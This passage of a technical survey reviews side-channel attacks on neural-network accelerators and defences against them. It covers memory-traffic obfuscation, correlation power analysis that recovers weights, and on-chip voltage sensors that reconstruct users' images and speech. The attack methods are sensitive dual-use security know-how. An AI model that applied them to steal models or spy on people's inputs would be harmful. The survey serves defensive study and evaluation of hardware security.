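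Ahmadi and colleagues proposed a replacement, ReDLock, that chooses the changes at random. With ReDLock, their attempt to undo the changes reduced the error rate only from 0.74 to 0.6, but latency doubled. They say the error rate should be close to 1 or higher for safety, and neither tool achieved that on these test networks, even before the attack. *DNN-Alias* (2023) later proposed balancing the layers, since attackers learn to recognize them by their distinctive data volumes and cycle counts.

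### Compression and fixed-size transfers

The sizes of compressed feature maps normally leak information, which HuffDuff exploits. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi used compression as a defence by hiding those sizes. Their accelerator cuts the data into tiles, compresses and encrypts each one, and packs them into 60-kilobyte bins. It always reads or writes a whole bin, padding any empty space, so an observer sees only equal transfers and doesn't know how many tiles each contains.

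The HuffDuff attack narrowed VGG-16 down to between 40 and 70 possible structures. Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that the SparseLock defence raises the number to about 10⁹⁸, and the attack failed when they tried it against SparseLock. They simulated the accelerator and its memory in software, and built a proof of concept on an AMD ZCU102 FPGA board to check that the design was practical.

SparseLock ran 1.7 times as fast as an unprotected accelerator without this compression, and about 47 percent faster than DNNCloak. It is probably fairer to compare it with an unprotected accelerator that also uses compression. Compression alone made the accelerator 2.5 times as fast, so the bins and the rest of the protection reduced its speed by about a third.

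In the paper on their next design, NeuroPlug, Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that all earlier defences share a weakness. If a layer's true traffic is X and the defence adds noise N, an observer sees X + N. X is the same on every run, so repeated measurements reveal the average or minimum of the noise. A malicious insider might leak any constants built into the hardware, and knowledge of typical networks rules out many of the remaining values. Shrivastava and Sarangi report using these three approaches to break all six defences they examined in at most 60,000 runs each, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on real chips.

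Some of these attacks rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. In the attack on DNNCloak, for instance, the observer looks for memory contents that stay the same after a write, since these are probably dummy data. Encrypting the data differently on each write would prevent this.

NeuroPlug makes the observed traffic C·X + N, where X is the true traffic, C is the compression ratio and N is added noise. C varies from layer to layer, and even the hardware's designer doesn't know it in advance. The accelerator leaves random gaps in its bins and takes the same time to process each bin. The noise settings are part of the encrypted network, so the owner can change them, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. For VGG-16, Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that an attacker would face about 10⁷⁰ possibilities, compared with 10²⁶ if the defence only added noise.

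They also measured how strongly the traffic correlates with the hidden properties of the network under each defence. The figures below are for Hua's attack, and lower is better:

| Defence | Correlation of traffic volume | Correlation of distance between a write and the next read |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| DNNCloak | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SparseLock | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.24 | 0.29 |
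| Random data, for comparison | 0.21 | 0.30 |

On this measure, NeuroPlug is hard to distinguish from random data, while SparseLock still leaks some information. But the same two researchers designed both and ran all the tests. Also, a huge number of possibilities does not rule out a cleverer attack the way a proof would.

In simulation, NeuroPlug was 15 percent faster than DNNCloak, a smaller lead than SparseLock's. Its extra circuits would take up about 1.6 square millimetres on a custom chip, compared with 5.5 for the accelerator. They also fit on a Virtex-7 FPGA, using 84,000 lookup tables. An observer can still see that a network has skip connections. Shrivastava and Sarangi do not consider power or electromagnetic attacks.

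A related approach fixes the rate of traffic. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) describes a "shaper", taken from an earlier design called Sesame, that sends memory requests at regular intervals. If there are too many requests, the accelerator waits, and if there are none, the shaper sends a fake one. A high rate wastes energy on fake requests during layers with a lot of arithmetic, while a low rate delays layers that need a lot of data. By planning the network's work around the shaper and the encryption, Banerjee and colleagues cut simulated latency by 20.5 percent for a cloud accelerator and 8.4 percent for a small local device. They compared against an accelerator that already had the protections, so these figures don't measure the slowdown relative to an unprotected one.

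### Detecting a spying neighbour

TMAM, the monitor that Chadalavada and colleagues propose for cloud FPGAs, detects spying instead of hiding the traffic. It raises an alarm in real time when memory accesses look like a Prime+Probe attack. Customers do not have to change their circuits, and the monitor does not interfere with normal accesses.

A monitor that looks for suspicious accesses does not close the leak. An attacker may already have learned something when the alarm goes off, and the cloud provider still has to decide how to respond. False alarms could also be a problem, and Li and colleagues dismissed an earlier detector of spying programs on GPUs as impractical because of them. The monitor also cannot detect someone passively recording the bus with a probe, because this produces no suspicious accesses.

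### Why splitting values does not help

A masked accelerator still has to fetch its random shares from memory. If it stored each weight as two shares, it would read 1,228,800 shares for AlexNet's second layer, which has 614,400 weights. An attacker who knows or guesses that there are two shares per weight can divide the total by two and use Hua's equations as before. Fresh random shares on every run would change the contents of the transfers but not their order or size, because the accelerator follows a fixed schedule.

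The leak from skipped zeros is a partial exception. The shares of a zero are usually nonzero, so counting nonzero shares would reveal almost nothing about the original values. But the accelerator could no longer save time by skipping zeros, and its layer dimensions would be as visible as before.

A designer who masks the arithmetic therefore needs to defend the memory separately or keep it out of reach, as in Dubey's small BNN, which stays on the chip. For larger networks, Lee and colleagues point to memory stacked in the same package as the processor, which leaves no external bus to probe. That would not stop another user of the same FPGA from timing accesses to shared memory.

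## How does correlation power analysis recover weights, and how far does it scale?

Memory traffic can reveal a network's layout, but an attacker also needs the weights to copy the network exactly. Correlation power analysis (CPA) is the standard method for recovering them from the chip's power draw.

The effect of a single weight is too small to see in one trace. Méndez Real and Salvador distinguish simple power analysis, in which an attacker reads one or a few traces by eye, from differential power analysis (DPA), which applies statistics to many traces. Correlation power analysis (CPA) is a type of DPA that uses correlation as its statistic.

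In the FPGA experiments described below, researchers recovered two to nine weights from small circuits on laboratory boards. There is much weaker evidence that CPA works on large accelerators, which store millions of weights and multiply many of them at once.

### Guess, predict and compare

The attacker runs the network on N known inputs and records a trace for each. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all. For each guess, they calculate what the circuit would have computed from each input if the guess were right. A leakage model, such as the Hamming weight, turns these results into N predictions of the power draw. The attacker then compares the predictions with the measurements using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

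ρ = Σ (Pₙ − P̄)(Hₙ − H̄) / √( Σ (Pₙ − P̄)² × Σ (Hₙ − H̄)² )

Pₙ is the measured power for input n, Hₙ is the prediction for that input, P̄ and H̄ are their averages, and each sum runs over all N inputs. The coefficient is 1 if the power increases perfectly linearly with the prediction, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker picks the guess whose coefficient is furthest from zero.

The formula removes the average and scale of both quantities, so a constant background power draw does not affect the result. Random noise lowers the coefficient of the correct guess, but enough traces make even a small correlation distinguishable from chance.

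Suppose that the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the power draw is exactly the Hamming weight of the product, without any noise. The products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary. The table shows the Hamming weights that four different guesses predict:

| Input | Measured power | Guess 3 | Guess 1 | Guess 5 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
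| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with power | | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Guesses 1 and 5 are clearly wrong, but guess 6 fits as well as the true weight, 3. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left and adds a zero, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. More traces would not distinguish 3 from 6, because the predicted power is the same for both at every positive input.

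### Why attackers target running sums

Yoshida and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated an attack on an 8-bit weight of 22. The wrong guesses with the highest correlations were 11, 44 and 88. With an input of 5, for example, the four weights give products of 55, 110, 220 and 440, which each have five ones in binary. Over the full range of positive and negative inputs, 22 still had the highest correlation, but by so little that measurement noise could easily have changed the order.

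Attackers on ciphers don't usually have this difficulty, because ciphers have a scrambling step that multiplication lacks. The encryption standard AES, for example, passes its data through a strongly nonlinear substitution table called the S-box, so even closely related guesses lead to very different predictions.

Addition helps distinguish these weights, though. Accelerators add each product to a running sum stored in a register. Suppose that in the example above the register already contains 5 when the product arrives. With the true weight of 3, its value changes to 8, 14, 20 or 26, and the Hamming distances from 5 are 3, 3, 2 and 5. A guess of 6 predicts new values of 11, 23, 35 and 47, at distances of 3, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation of the wrong guess falls from 1.00 to 0.13, because doubling the weight shifts the bits of the product but not those of the whole sum, since the 5 is not doubled.

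Published attacks on accelerators therefore concentrate on accumulated sums. But the attacker has to know what the register held before each step, which depends on the weights the circuit has already used. So the weights have to be recovered in order, and an early mistake leads to errors in the later ones.

Yoshida and colleagues saw this in their measurements. At one position in their array, the true weights were 22, 46 and 73, and the attack returned 11, 23 and 36. After returning half the true value for the first weight, it halved the others too. Halving all the weights also halves the running sum, so the wrong weights are nearly consistent with one another and fit the measurements almost as well as the right ones.

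### A few weights of a binarized network

Dubey and colleagues attacked their BNN engine before protecting it. The engine ran on a Xilinx Kintex-7 FPGA on a SAKURA-X, a board designed for side-channel research. Its adder tree adds a pixel if the weight is +1 and subtracts it if the weight is −1. A register after the second stage of the tree holds a combination of four pixels, so its value depends on four one-bit weights and the attacker has 16 guesses to test. The number of guesses rises to 256 after the third stage and 65,536 after the fourth.

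Every register in the tree takes a new value each clock cycle, so Dubey and colleagues used Hamming distance as their leakage model and wrote a simulator to calculate how many bits change in each cycle.

With 100,000 traces, the correct guess and the guess with all four signs reversed both stood out clearly, while the other 14 showed no correlation. Reversing the signs negates each sum, and about as many bits change between two negated sums as between the originals. Dubey and colleagues expected this false match and say it does not affect the attack.

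According to the paper's abstract, attacks on the unprotected design can succeed with only 200 traces, but the body reports that the correct guess for the four weights reached 99.99 percent confidence only after 40,000 to 45,000 traces.

The larger figure comes from the original, unprotected circuit, and the smaller from the masked version with its random-number generator switched off. Dubey and colleagues treat the two as equally insecure because masking without random numbers hides nothing. But the masked version is a different circuit with extra stages, and they attacked its activation function and output layer as well as its adder tree. They do not explain the gap between the figures. For the adder tree of an ordinary BNN engine, 40,000 to 45,000 is the more relevant figure.

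Even that comes from favourable conditions. Dubey and colleagues describe their platform as low-noise and expect attacks in real life to need more traces.

Dubey and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on only a tiny part of the network. With 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs, the network has about 2.9 million weights. They plausibly argue that an attacker could reuse the same traces to recover the other weights, neuron by neuron and layer by layer, and could recover the biases from the last addition or from the sign of the result.

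### Nine weights in a systolic array

Yoshida and colleagues attacked 8-bit weights, which are more typical of commercial accelerators. They built two systolic arrays, each a three-by-three grid of processing elements, on the Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA of a ZUIHO evaluation board. They tried to recover nine secret weights, using 20,000 traces from the wavefront array and 50,000 from the array modelled on Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

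The arrays use each weight three times with different inputs, so the attacker gets three chances to recover it. Ordinary CPA succeeded for seven of the nine processing elements in the wavefront array and five of the nine sums in the TPU-style array. When it failed, it mostly produced weights about half the correct size.

The first weight in each sum was the hardest to recover, as the simulation had predicted. For a first weight of −92, the correct guess had the highest correlation after about 200 traces, but other guesses stayed close no matter how many more traces the researchers added. For the next weight, −20, the correct guess had a clearly higher correlation than the others after fewer than 100 traces.

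Yoshida and colleagues reduced the problem with a method they call "chain CPA". It keeps several of the best guesses for the first weight, rather than only one, and follows each through the rest of the sum. It then chooses the chain with the highest correlation at the last step. If it keeps four guesses, a chain of three weights requires 2,304 correlations, compared with 16.8 million for testing every combination.

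The attack recovered all nine weights from the wavefront array. In the TPU-style array, it recovered six and left two candidates for each of the other three. For each of these three weights, two of the three attempts returned exactly a quarter of the correct value, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong value.

A real attacker would not have the correct values to check against. Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the recovered weights into a second device and comparing its outputs with the victim's. But they knew of no study showing that this could confirm each weight.

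### When neighbouring columns share an input

A larger array could be harder to attack because it is noisier, but Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, found another reason. They compared a single column of three processing elements with a grid of three such columns, both on a SAKURA-G FPGA board. Each element stored an 8-bit weight and passed its partial sum to the next, as in the TPU-style array.

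In the single column, direct CPA failed on the first weight even with 100,000 traces. The correct value ranked only about 50th out of 256. Li and colleagues kept the 50 best guesses and followed each through the two later weights, much as in chain CPA. With this method, 20,000 traces were enough to recover all three weights.

Even with 460,000 traces, the same approach recovered only three of the nine weights, all in one column of the grid. The researchers then tried a stronger attacker who owns an identical device and can load any weights into it. This attacker measures the second device with all its weights set to zero and subtracts the result from the victim's traces. This removes the power unrelated to the multiplications, but the attack still recovered only the same three weights.

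Noise was not the main reason. Li and colleagues repeated both attacks on simulated traces without any noise and again recovered just one column.

The main obstacle is how inputs move through the grid. Each input enters on the left and moves one column to the right each clock tick, so elements in neighbouring columns can simultaneously update sums that depend on the same input. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between bit changes in different elements. It was zero for most pairs, but 0.29 for one pair and −0.13 for another. When an attacker tests guesses about one element, its neighbour's power draw also varies with the input and can make a wrong guess fit better, an effect that does not average out as random noise does.

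Li and colleagues confirmed the explanation by setting the weights in two of the columns to zero. They could then recover the remaining column's weights within 30,000 traces, whichever column it was.

With all three columns active, the last was the easiest to attack because the inputs stop there. To recover the rest of the grid, Li and colleagues loaded the last column's weights into the identical device and subtracted its traces from the target's, which largely removed that column's contribution. They could then attack the middle column in the same way, followed by the first.

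| Attack on the grid | Traces from the victim | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CPA | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| CPA with one subtraction, all weights zero | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| CPA with subtraction column by column | 40,000 | 9 of 9 |

The figure of 40,000 excludes measurements on the second device. The attack needs two of these for every victim trace, so the researchers, who collected 60,000 victim traces, needed another 120,000 measurements. The attacker must also have a second device that behaves like the victim's. Still, the result shows that a failed attack does not prove a design is secure, since an attack on the grid failed with 460,000 traces and a better analysis later succeeded with far fewer.

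Recovery also depended on the leakage model. When Li and colleagues used Hamming weight instead of Hamming distance, or tracked only a single bit, they recovered none of the grid's weights.

### How many neurons can run at once?

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, studied the effect of shared inputs more systematically. In their accelerator, each processing element calculates one neuron of a fully connected layer. All elements receive the same input at the same time, and each multiplies it by a different weight. The attacker measures the power consumption of the whole chip and tries to recover the weights of one element.

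They began with simulations in which register switching was the only source of power consumption. As the number of elements n grew, the correlation of the correct guess fell roughly as

ρ(n) = a × e^(−bn) + c

where a, b and c depend on the circuit and on which step of the sum the attacker targets. The correlation does not fall to zero. For the eighth step, for example, it levels off at about 0.39, which would be plenty for many attacks. But the wrong guesses also correlate with the power, because every element responds to the same input. With about 10 elements, the best wrong guess overtook the correct one when the attacker targeted the first product. For later sums, this happened at about 15.

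The limit was lower on real hardware, a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA on a CW305 board. Even with a single element, Brosch and colleagues could not recover the first weight from the first product, because loading the next input affected the traces more than storing the result. They had to guess the first two weights together, testing 65,536 combinations. This worked with about 20,000 traces, but the correct pair's correlation was only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's (about 0.79 versus 0.77).

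With eight or more elements, the attack recovered no correct weights from 100,000 traces. Choosing a later step did not help, even under the assumption that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights. Weights from a trained digit recognizer gave similar results to random ones.

The limit of eight applies only to elements that share an input. If the elements process unrelated inputs, as in most ciphers, those not being attacked add random noise, and an attacker can compensate by collecting more traces. Brosch and colleagues use this difference to explain why Yoshida's attack worked on a nine-element array. They leave the study of circuits that mix shared and separate inputs to future research.

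Brosch and colleagues conclude that an accelerator with more than 15 elements working on the same input does not need masking against attacks on whole-chip power. That seems too strong as general advice, because they tested only CPA and did not use an identical device for comparison. Li's grid had also looked safe until the researchers used such a device. Brosch and colleagues also warn that an attacker who holds an electromagnetic probe close to the chip can pick up the signal from a small group of elements.

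Their result fits what other researchers have found on larger accelerators. In a 2024 attack they cite, Gongye and colleagues could recover the weights of convolution kernels on a highly parallel design only by setting all the inputs except one to zero.

The low clock speeds in these experiments are another reason for caution. Brosch and colleagues ran their FPGA at 1 MHz, Li's team used 1.5 MHz, and Dubey's used 24 MHz. At higher speeds, the power draw of successive clock cycles overlaps, so a single step is harder to isolate.

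### From nine weights to a whole network

In *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) review the field and ask whether these methods could copy a complete modern network. They point out that most papers on extracting weights demonstrate the method on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights. The work increases in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with millions of them would take a lot of work to extract. Li and colleagues make the same point, but add that attacks that query a network and study its outputs also take more work as the network grows.

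Errors may be a bigger problem than the effort required. To attack the second layer, the attacker must know its inputs, which are the first layer's outputs. The attacker calculates these from the weights already recovered, so any mistakes carry over. Horváth and colleagues give the example of MobileNet, an image classifier for phones and other small devices. If the first layer's errors are random with variance σ², and each value in the second layer depends on 27 of the affected values, the variance there grows to about 27σ², which makes the typical error about five times as large.

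Horváth and colleagues also simulated how closely a stolen copy's weights must match the originals. They added random noise to the weights of several image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the correlation between the original and altered weights. MobileNet needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its accuracy above 77.8 percent. The best extraction accuracy they found in the literature was 99.75 percent, so they consider it infeasible to copy MobileNet accurately with current methods.

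Other networks tolerated more noise. DenseNet-121 stayed above 80 percent accuracy with a correlation of only 0.997, although it has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27. Among ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, however, the deeper networks were more sensitive to noise.

A real theft could turn out differently from the simulation. The simulation adds random noise to all the weights, whereas Yoshida's attack recovered many weights exactly and returned half or a quarter of the correct value for others. A thief with suitable data could also train the imperfect copy further. Horváth and colleagues note that even weights with errors may be good enough for crafting inputs that fool the original network.

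They report higher recovery rates for BNNs, from 99.99 to 100 percent. But the 99.99 percent figure, which they attribute to Dubey and colleagues, appears to be a misunderstanding. In Dubey's paper, that number is the statistical confidence that a correlation is real, not the share of weights the attack recovered.

Horváth and colleagues also took electromagnetic measurements of a commercial Xilinx accelerator on a ZCU104 board. They tested whether the traces reveal the shape of a kernel, since most attacks on structure assume that kernels are square, but did not try to extract the weights. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 1×4 kernel and a 2×2 kernel produced very similar traces that differed slightly in timing. They could also tell a 3×4 kernel from a 4×3 one, although both need the same number of multiplications.

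In another test on the same board, they trained a model to predict from the electromagnetic signal which handwritten digit the accelerator was processing. It was right 88.6 percent of the time without any knowledge of the network's structure or weights. This shows that a commercial accelerator can leak information about its input, but it is not evidence that CPA can recover the weights.

### Weights with more bits

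The FPGA attacks above recovered weights of one or eight bits. Many networks, especially outside small devices, store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. These have one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction, which contains the significant digits. Each weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, compared with 256 for an eight-bit weight, and earlier attacks often recovered only an approximate value.

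Researchers disagree about whether longer weights are safer. Horváth and colleagues say that weights become harder to extract correctly as the number of bits increases. Dubey and colleagues suggest that longer weights could make an attack easier on a circuit that processes one weight at a time, because there is more signal to measure. Brosch and colleagues argue that length does not matter much, since guessing two 8-bit weights together is like guessing one 16-bit weight.

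Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight. Their target was an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller (an ordinary small processor) on a ChipWhisperer-Lite board, not an FPGA. They used a template attack instead of CPA. In a template attack, the attacker first uses a device they control to learn what the traces look like for different Hamming weights, then chooses the guess that best explains the victim's traces.

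The learning phase used 50,000 traces from 500 networks with random weights. After that, 171 traces from the victim were enough to recover the exact weight in 99 percent of trials, and 263 or more were enough in every trial.

Fillo and colleagues tested about 64,000 candidates for the weight instead of all 4.3 billion possible values. They assumed that the weight was between −2 and 2 and searched this range in steps of 0.0001, using only the leading bits of each product. They then searched the six most promising regions more finely, and finally compared individual floating-point values.

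The ties from the toy example also appeared here. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, not its fraction. The true weight was 1.43, and the other five candidates left after the first search were close to one half, one quarter, one eighth and one sixteenth of that value, and its negative. In one sequence of traces, the attack needed 7 traces to rule out all the nearest neighbours of the true weight, but 446 to rule out all of these scaled versions.

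This shows that 32-bit precision alone does not protect a weight. It is weaker evidence about accelerators, because the microcontroller carried out one operation at a time and calculated each floating-point product in software, over many small steps. Each step gave the attacker another chance to observe the result. Fillo and colleagues also used the same physical board for learning and for the attack, which avoided any differences between devices. They recovered only the first weight of the first layer, where the attacker can choose the input directly.

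## What else do power signals reveal, and can another user of the chip read them?

In the FPGA attacks on weights described so far, researchers measured the signal with equipment attached to the board or held near it. Another user of the same chip could instead build a voltage sensor from ordinary FPGA logic. With such sensors, researchers have recovered a few weights, images, spoken words, and some of an accelerator's design settings.

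Most of these attacks train a machine-learning model to recover the secret from a trace, rather than using CPA. The attacker collects the training traces by running known inputs or known designs on their own board. This method can pick up patterns that no leakage model describes, but it works only if the attacker's board and circuit behave much like the victim's.

### Sensing voltage from inside the chip

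An on-chip sensor measures how long a signal takes to pass through the attacker's own logic. The signal slows slightly when a neighbouring circuit pulls down the shared supply voltage. The two main types of sensor are ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters (TDCs). Moini and colleagues explain that a ring oscillator needs a long measurement period to be precise, so it misses brief changes in voltage. Most of the attacks below use a TDC, which can take a reading within a single clock cycle.

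An on-chip sensor is much less precise than a good probe. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues measured the difference in 2022, in the first remote attack on a network's weights (*High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*). They attacked the multiply-accumulate hardware of a BNN on a SAKURA-X board. This hardware added one weighted input to a running sum each clock cycle. The attacker knew the inputs and the network's layout, and used the same statistics as the CPA attacks with probes.

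The attack targeted the first three weights, which have only eight possible combinations. The correct guess reached 99.99 percent confidence after 400 traces from an oscilloscope, but needed 25,000 from the on-chip sensor.

Even the larger number depended on the researchers running 256 copies of a multiply-accumulate unit at the same time, because the signal from one was too faint. Dubey and colleagues expect the attack to work with fewer copies if the attacker collects more traces. But a real accelerator would usually give its 256 units different weights, so their signals would not simply add up. The experiments of Brosch and colleagues suggest that units sharing an input would interfere with each other. The result shows that weights can leak to a neighbour, but it is weak evidence that a neighbour could copy a whole network.

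### Recovering images

Inputs are harder to measure repeatedly than weights, but an attacker can recognize a picture without recovering every pixel. Wei and colleagues used an oscilloscope to attack a CNN accelerator on a SAKURA-G board. They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

An insider who knows the network's structure but not its weights can find the outline of a digit by looking in the power signal for the moments when the circuit is processing plain background. An insider who has run chosen images beforehand can recover more of the detail inside the outline. A classifier correctly labelled up to 89 percent of the recovered digits.

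Moini and colleagues did something similar with an on-chip sensor. Their victim was a BNN with two convolution layers and two fully connected layers that recognized 98.24 percent of MNIST digits. Again, the attacker did not know the weights. Pixel values are near 255 in the pen strokes and near 0 in the background. Adding and subtracting large numbers flips more bits, so the voltage drops further while the circuit processes a stroke. The attacker averaged the readings from many runs and used a threshold to separate strokes from background.

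The table shows how closely the recovered version of one digit correlated with the original, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| FPGA | Sensor next to the accelerator | Sensor on the far side of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 board | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| VCU118 board | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Amazon F1 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The picture got worse with distance but remained recognizable. The larger problem for the attacker is that the victim must process the same image many times. On the two local boards, it did so 3,000 times, although the digit became recognizable after about 200.

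A trained model can avoid this repetition. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) describes such an attack, which Meyers developed with Lukas Huegle and others. The researchers attacked LeNet, a small CNN that they had built with FINN using low-precision numbers. They ran 60,000 known images on their own board and trained a second network to turn the traces into pictures. They then tried to recover 10,000 images that this second network had not seen.

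The next table compares how many of the original and recovered images a LeNet classifier labelled correctly. It gives the better result from two ways of training the attacker's network. Except in the last row, the attacker trained on one board and attacked another of the same type.

| Images | Board | Originals labelled correctly | Recovered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PYNQ-Z1 | 98.7% | 96.4% |
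| MNIST, victim with different weights | PYNQ-Z1 | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | PYNQ-Z1 | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| MNIST | ZCU104 | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| MNIST | ZCU104, same board for training | 98.9% | 73.0% |

The second row matters because an attacker who wants someone's images may know only that the victim uses a popular architecture. Temperature made little difference either. With the victim's PYNQ-Z1 at 0 or 70 °C, the attack still produced recognizable digits about 95 percent of the time. The larger chip on the ZCU104 was harder to attack, probably because its voltage fluctuates less. With that model, differences between two boards of the same type lowered the attack's success rate by 18 percentage points.

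These percentages overstate how closely the recovered images match the originals, because a network trained only on digits tends to produce digits even from a poor trace. In the best case, the classifier recognized 96 percent of the recovered images, but their average structural similarity to the originals was only 0.62, on a scale where identical images score 1. The attacker usually learns which digit the user wrote, but not exactly how it looked.

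### Larger photographs

Digits on a plain background are an easy case. Etim and colleagues tried colour photographs from ImageNet, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, on a PYNQ-Z2 board with a TDC. The victim's circuit contained only one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights. The attacker knew the network's architecture and the circuit's schedule of operations.

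In one version of the attack, the researchers assumed that the signal follows the brightness of each pixel, which they call optimistic. They reconstructed five photographs, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.42. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because just shrinking the photographs to the size of the filter's output and enlarging them again reduced the score from a perfect 1 to 0.78.

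A circuit leaks the picture's real colours only if it processes red, green and blue one after another. If it processes them at the same time, the attacker recovers only a grey picture. Colouring it with a machine-learning tool makes it look more convincing, but Etim and colleagues found that this brought it no closer to the original on average.

The other version assumes the signal follows the Hamming weight of each pixel, which is closer to how the chip behaves. This scrambles the brightness levels, since a pixel value of 127 has seven ones in binary and 128 has only one. But the shapes remain, and networks trained on pictures converted this way still labeled 59 to 74 percent of 50,000 test images correctly, choosing from a thousand labels.

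That test used exact Hamming weights calculated in software. With measured Hamming weights, the attacker's most successful network identified four of nine photographs. The researchers had chosen six of the nine for their unusually high contrast, and none of the attacker's networks identified any of the other three, which had low contrast. The exact Hamming weights therefore contain enough information to classify the photographs, but the sensor loses much of it.

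The researchers also slowed down the victim circuit and amplified its signal. The sensor could record only half an image at a time, so the victim had to process each image twice. Etim and colleagues call the work a "proof-of-concept leakage study", which seems right.

### Recovering speech

Meyers, Johannes Reibold and Mehdi Tahoori extended the trained-model approach to sound. They used Google's Speech Commands dataset, which has about 106,000 one-second recordings of single words, drawn from a list of 35 and spoken by 2,618 people. They attacked a LeNet-style network with four convolution layers and two fully connected layers, built with FINN. Its input was a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. The attacker knew the accelerator and the whole network, including its weights.

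The victim's network recognized 92.2 percent of the original recordings. The attacker recovered spectrograms from single traces on a PYNQ-Z2, and the same network recognized 81.0 percent of them. On the larger ZCU104, it recognized 62.7 percent. Guessing would give 2.9 percent. The attacker can also convert the spectrograms back to sound, and the researchers report that people can understand the words.

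The attacker may have succeeded partly because it had trained on the same 35 words. In seven further experiments, the researchers left five words out of the attacker's training data but tested on all 35. Average recognition fell to 74.4 percent, but that average includes the 30 familiar words. If the attacker still recognized about 81 percent of those, it would have recognized only around a third of the new ones. That is much better than chance, but an attacker listening to ordinary conversation would constantly encounter new words.

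The attack's success also depended on how the victim network represents sound. Recognition reached at most 35.8 percent against a network that takes the raw sound wave instead of a spectrogram. The attacker could recover the loudness over time but not the individual frequencies.

### Recovering only the category

An attacker may be satisfied with learning what kind of input a network is processing, without recovering the input itself. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) call this "semantic leakage" in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*. They attacked a CNN with two-bit weights and activations that correctly labelled 89 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They built it with FINN on a ZCU104 and recorded its electromagnetic signal with a probe on the back of the board.

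Another network, trained on most of the traces and tested on the remaining 1,000, guessed the category correctly 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Earlier researchers achieved higher accuracy on AMD's Vitis AI, a commercial tool that runs layers on a shared engine.

The leak varied with how the designer had arranged the hardware. FINN lets a designer fold a layer, which means running several of its neurons on the same circuit in turn. With 16 circuits for 64 neurons, for example, each circuit handles four. More folding saves space but takes longer, and Liu and colleagues found that it also reduces the leak:

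| Amount of folding | Images per second | Category guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,144 | 50.2% |
| Medium | 1,531 | 39.2% |
| High | 241 | 26.6% |

On these numbers, folding gives up a lot of speed for partial protection. The most folded design was 13 times slower than the least folded, and an attacker could still identify the category more than twice as often as by chance.

The attacker's trained model did not transfer to other implementations of the same network, which is a greater obstacle. Liu and colleagues built the network in four ways, using different parts of the FPGA for storage and arithmetic. A model trained on traces from one version mostly did no better than chance on the others, and at best reached 15 percent. The attacker therefore needs to know quite precisely how the victim built the accelerator. Liu and colleagues also used a probe, so it is unclear whether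 an on-chip sensor would pick up enough of the signal.

A dishonest supplier could train a network so that its power use reveals more about its output. Meyers and co-workers trained BNNs to have a more distinct power pattern for each output label, then tried to recover the labels with on-chip sensors on ZCU104 boards. The extra training improved recovery by up to 33 percent. The attacker needs labelled traces from a copy of the device but does not have to change the victim's hardware. A customer who only checks that the network gives the right answers would probably not notice.

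### Recovering the hardware settings

The power signal can reveal how a designer folded a network. A more heavily folded layer takes longer and uses fewer circuits at once, which changes the length and rhythm of the trace. Meyers, Dennis Gnad and Tahoori tested this on FINN accelerators using five TDCs on the same chip.

The victim networks were digit recognizers with three hidden layers of 16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons each, and a small CNN. Implementing them with different foldings gave 26 designs. The attacker did not know the inputs, but knew the number of layers and when each one was active. After training on traces from one PYNQ-Z1 board, the attacker's model identified the folding on another board with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 93 percent at worst, when the second board ran at temperatures between 0 and 70 °C.

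An attacker trying to learn a network's structure has to account for folding. A model trained on unfolded layers always identified correctly whether an unfolded layer had 16, 20 or 32 neurons. On folded layers, it was right only 44 percent of the time, not much better than guessing among the three sizes. Training on a mixture of foldings raised the accuracy to 79 percent, with 64 neurons added as a fourth option. Once the attacker had identified the folding as fourfold, a model trained only on fourfold designs was right every time.

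The percentages measure only how often the model picks the right answer from those it saw in training. It would get a layer with 48 neurons wrong because 48 was not one of those answers. An attacker could add more widths and foldings to the training data, but would have to build an accelerator for each new configuration and record its traces.

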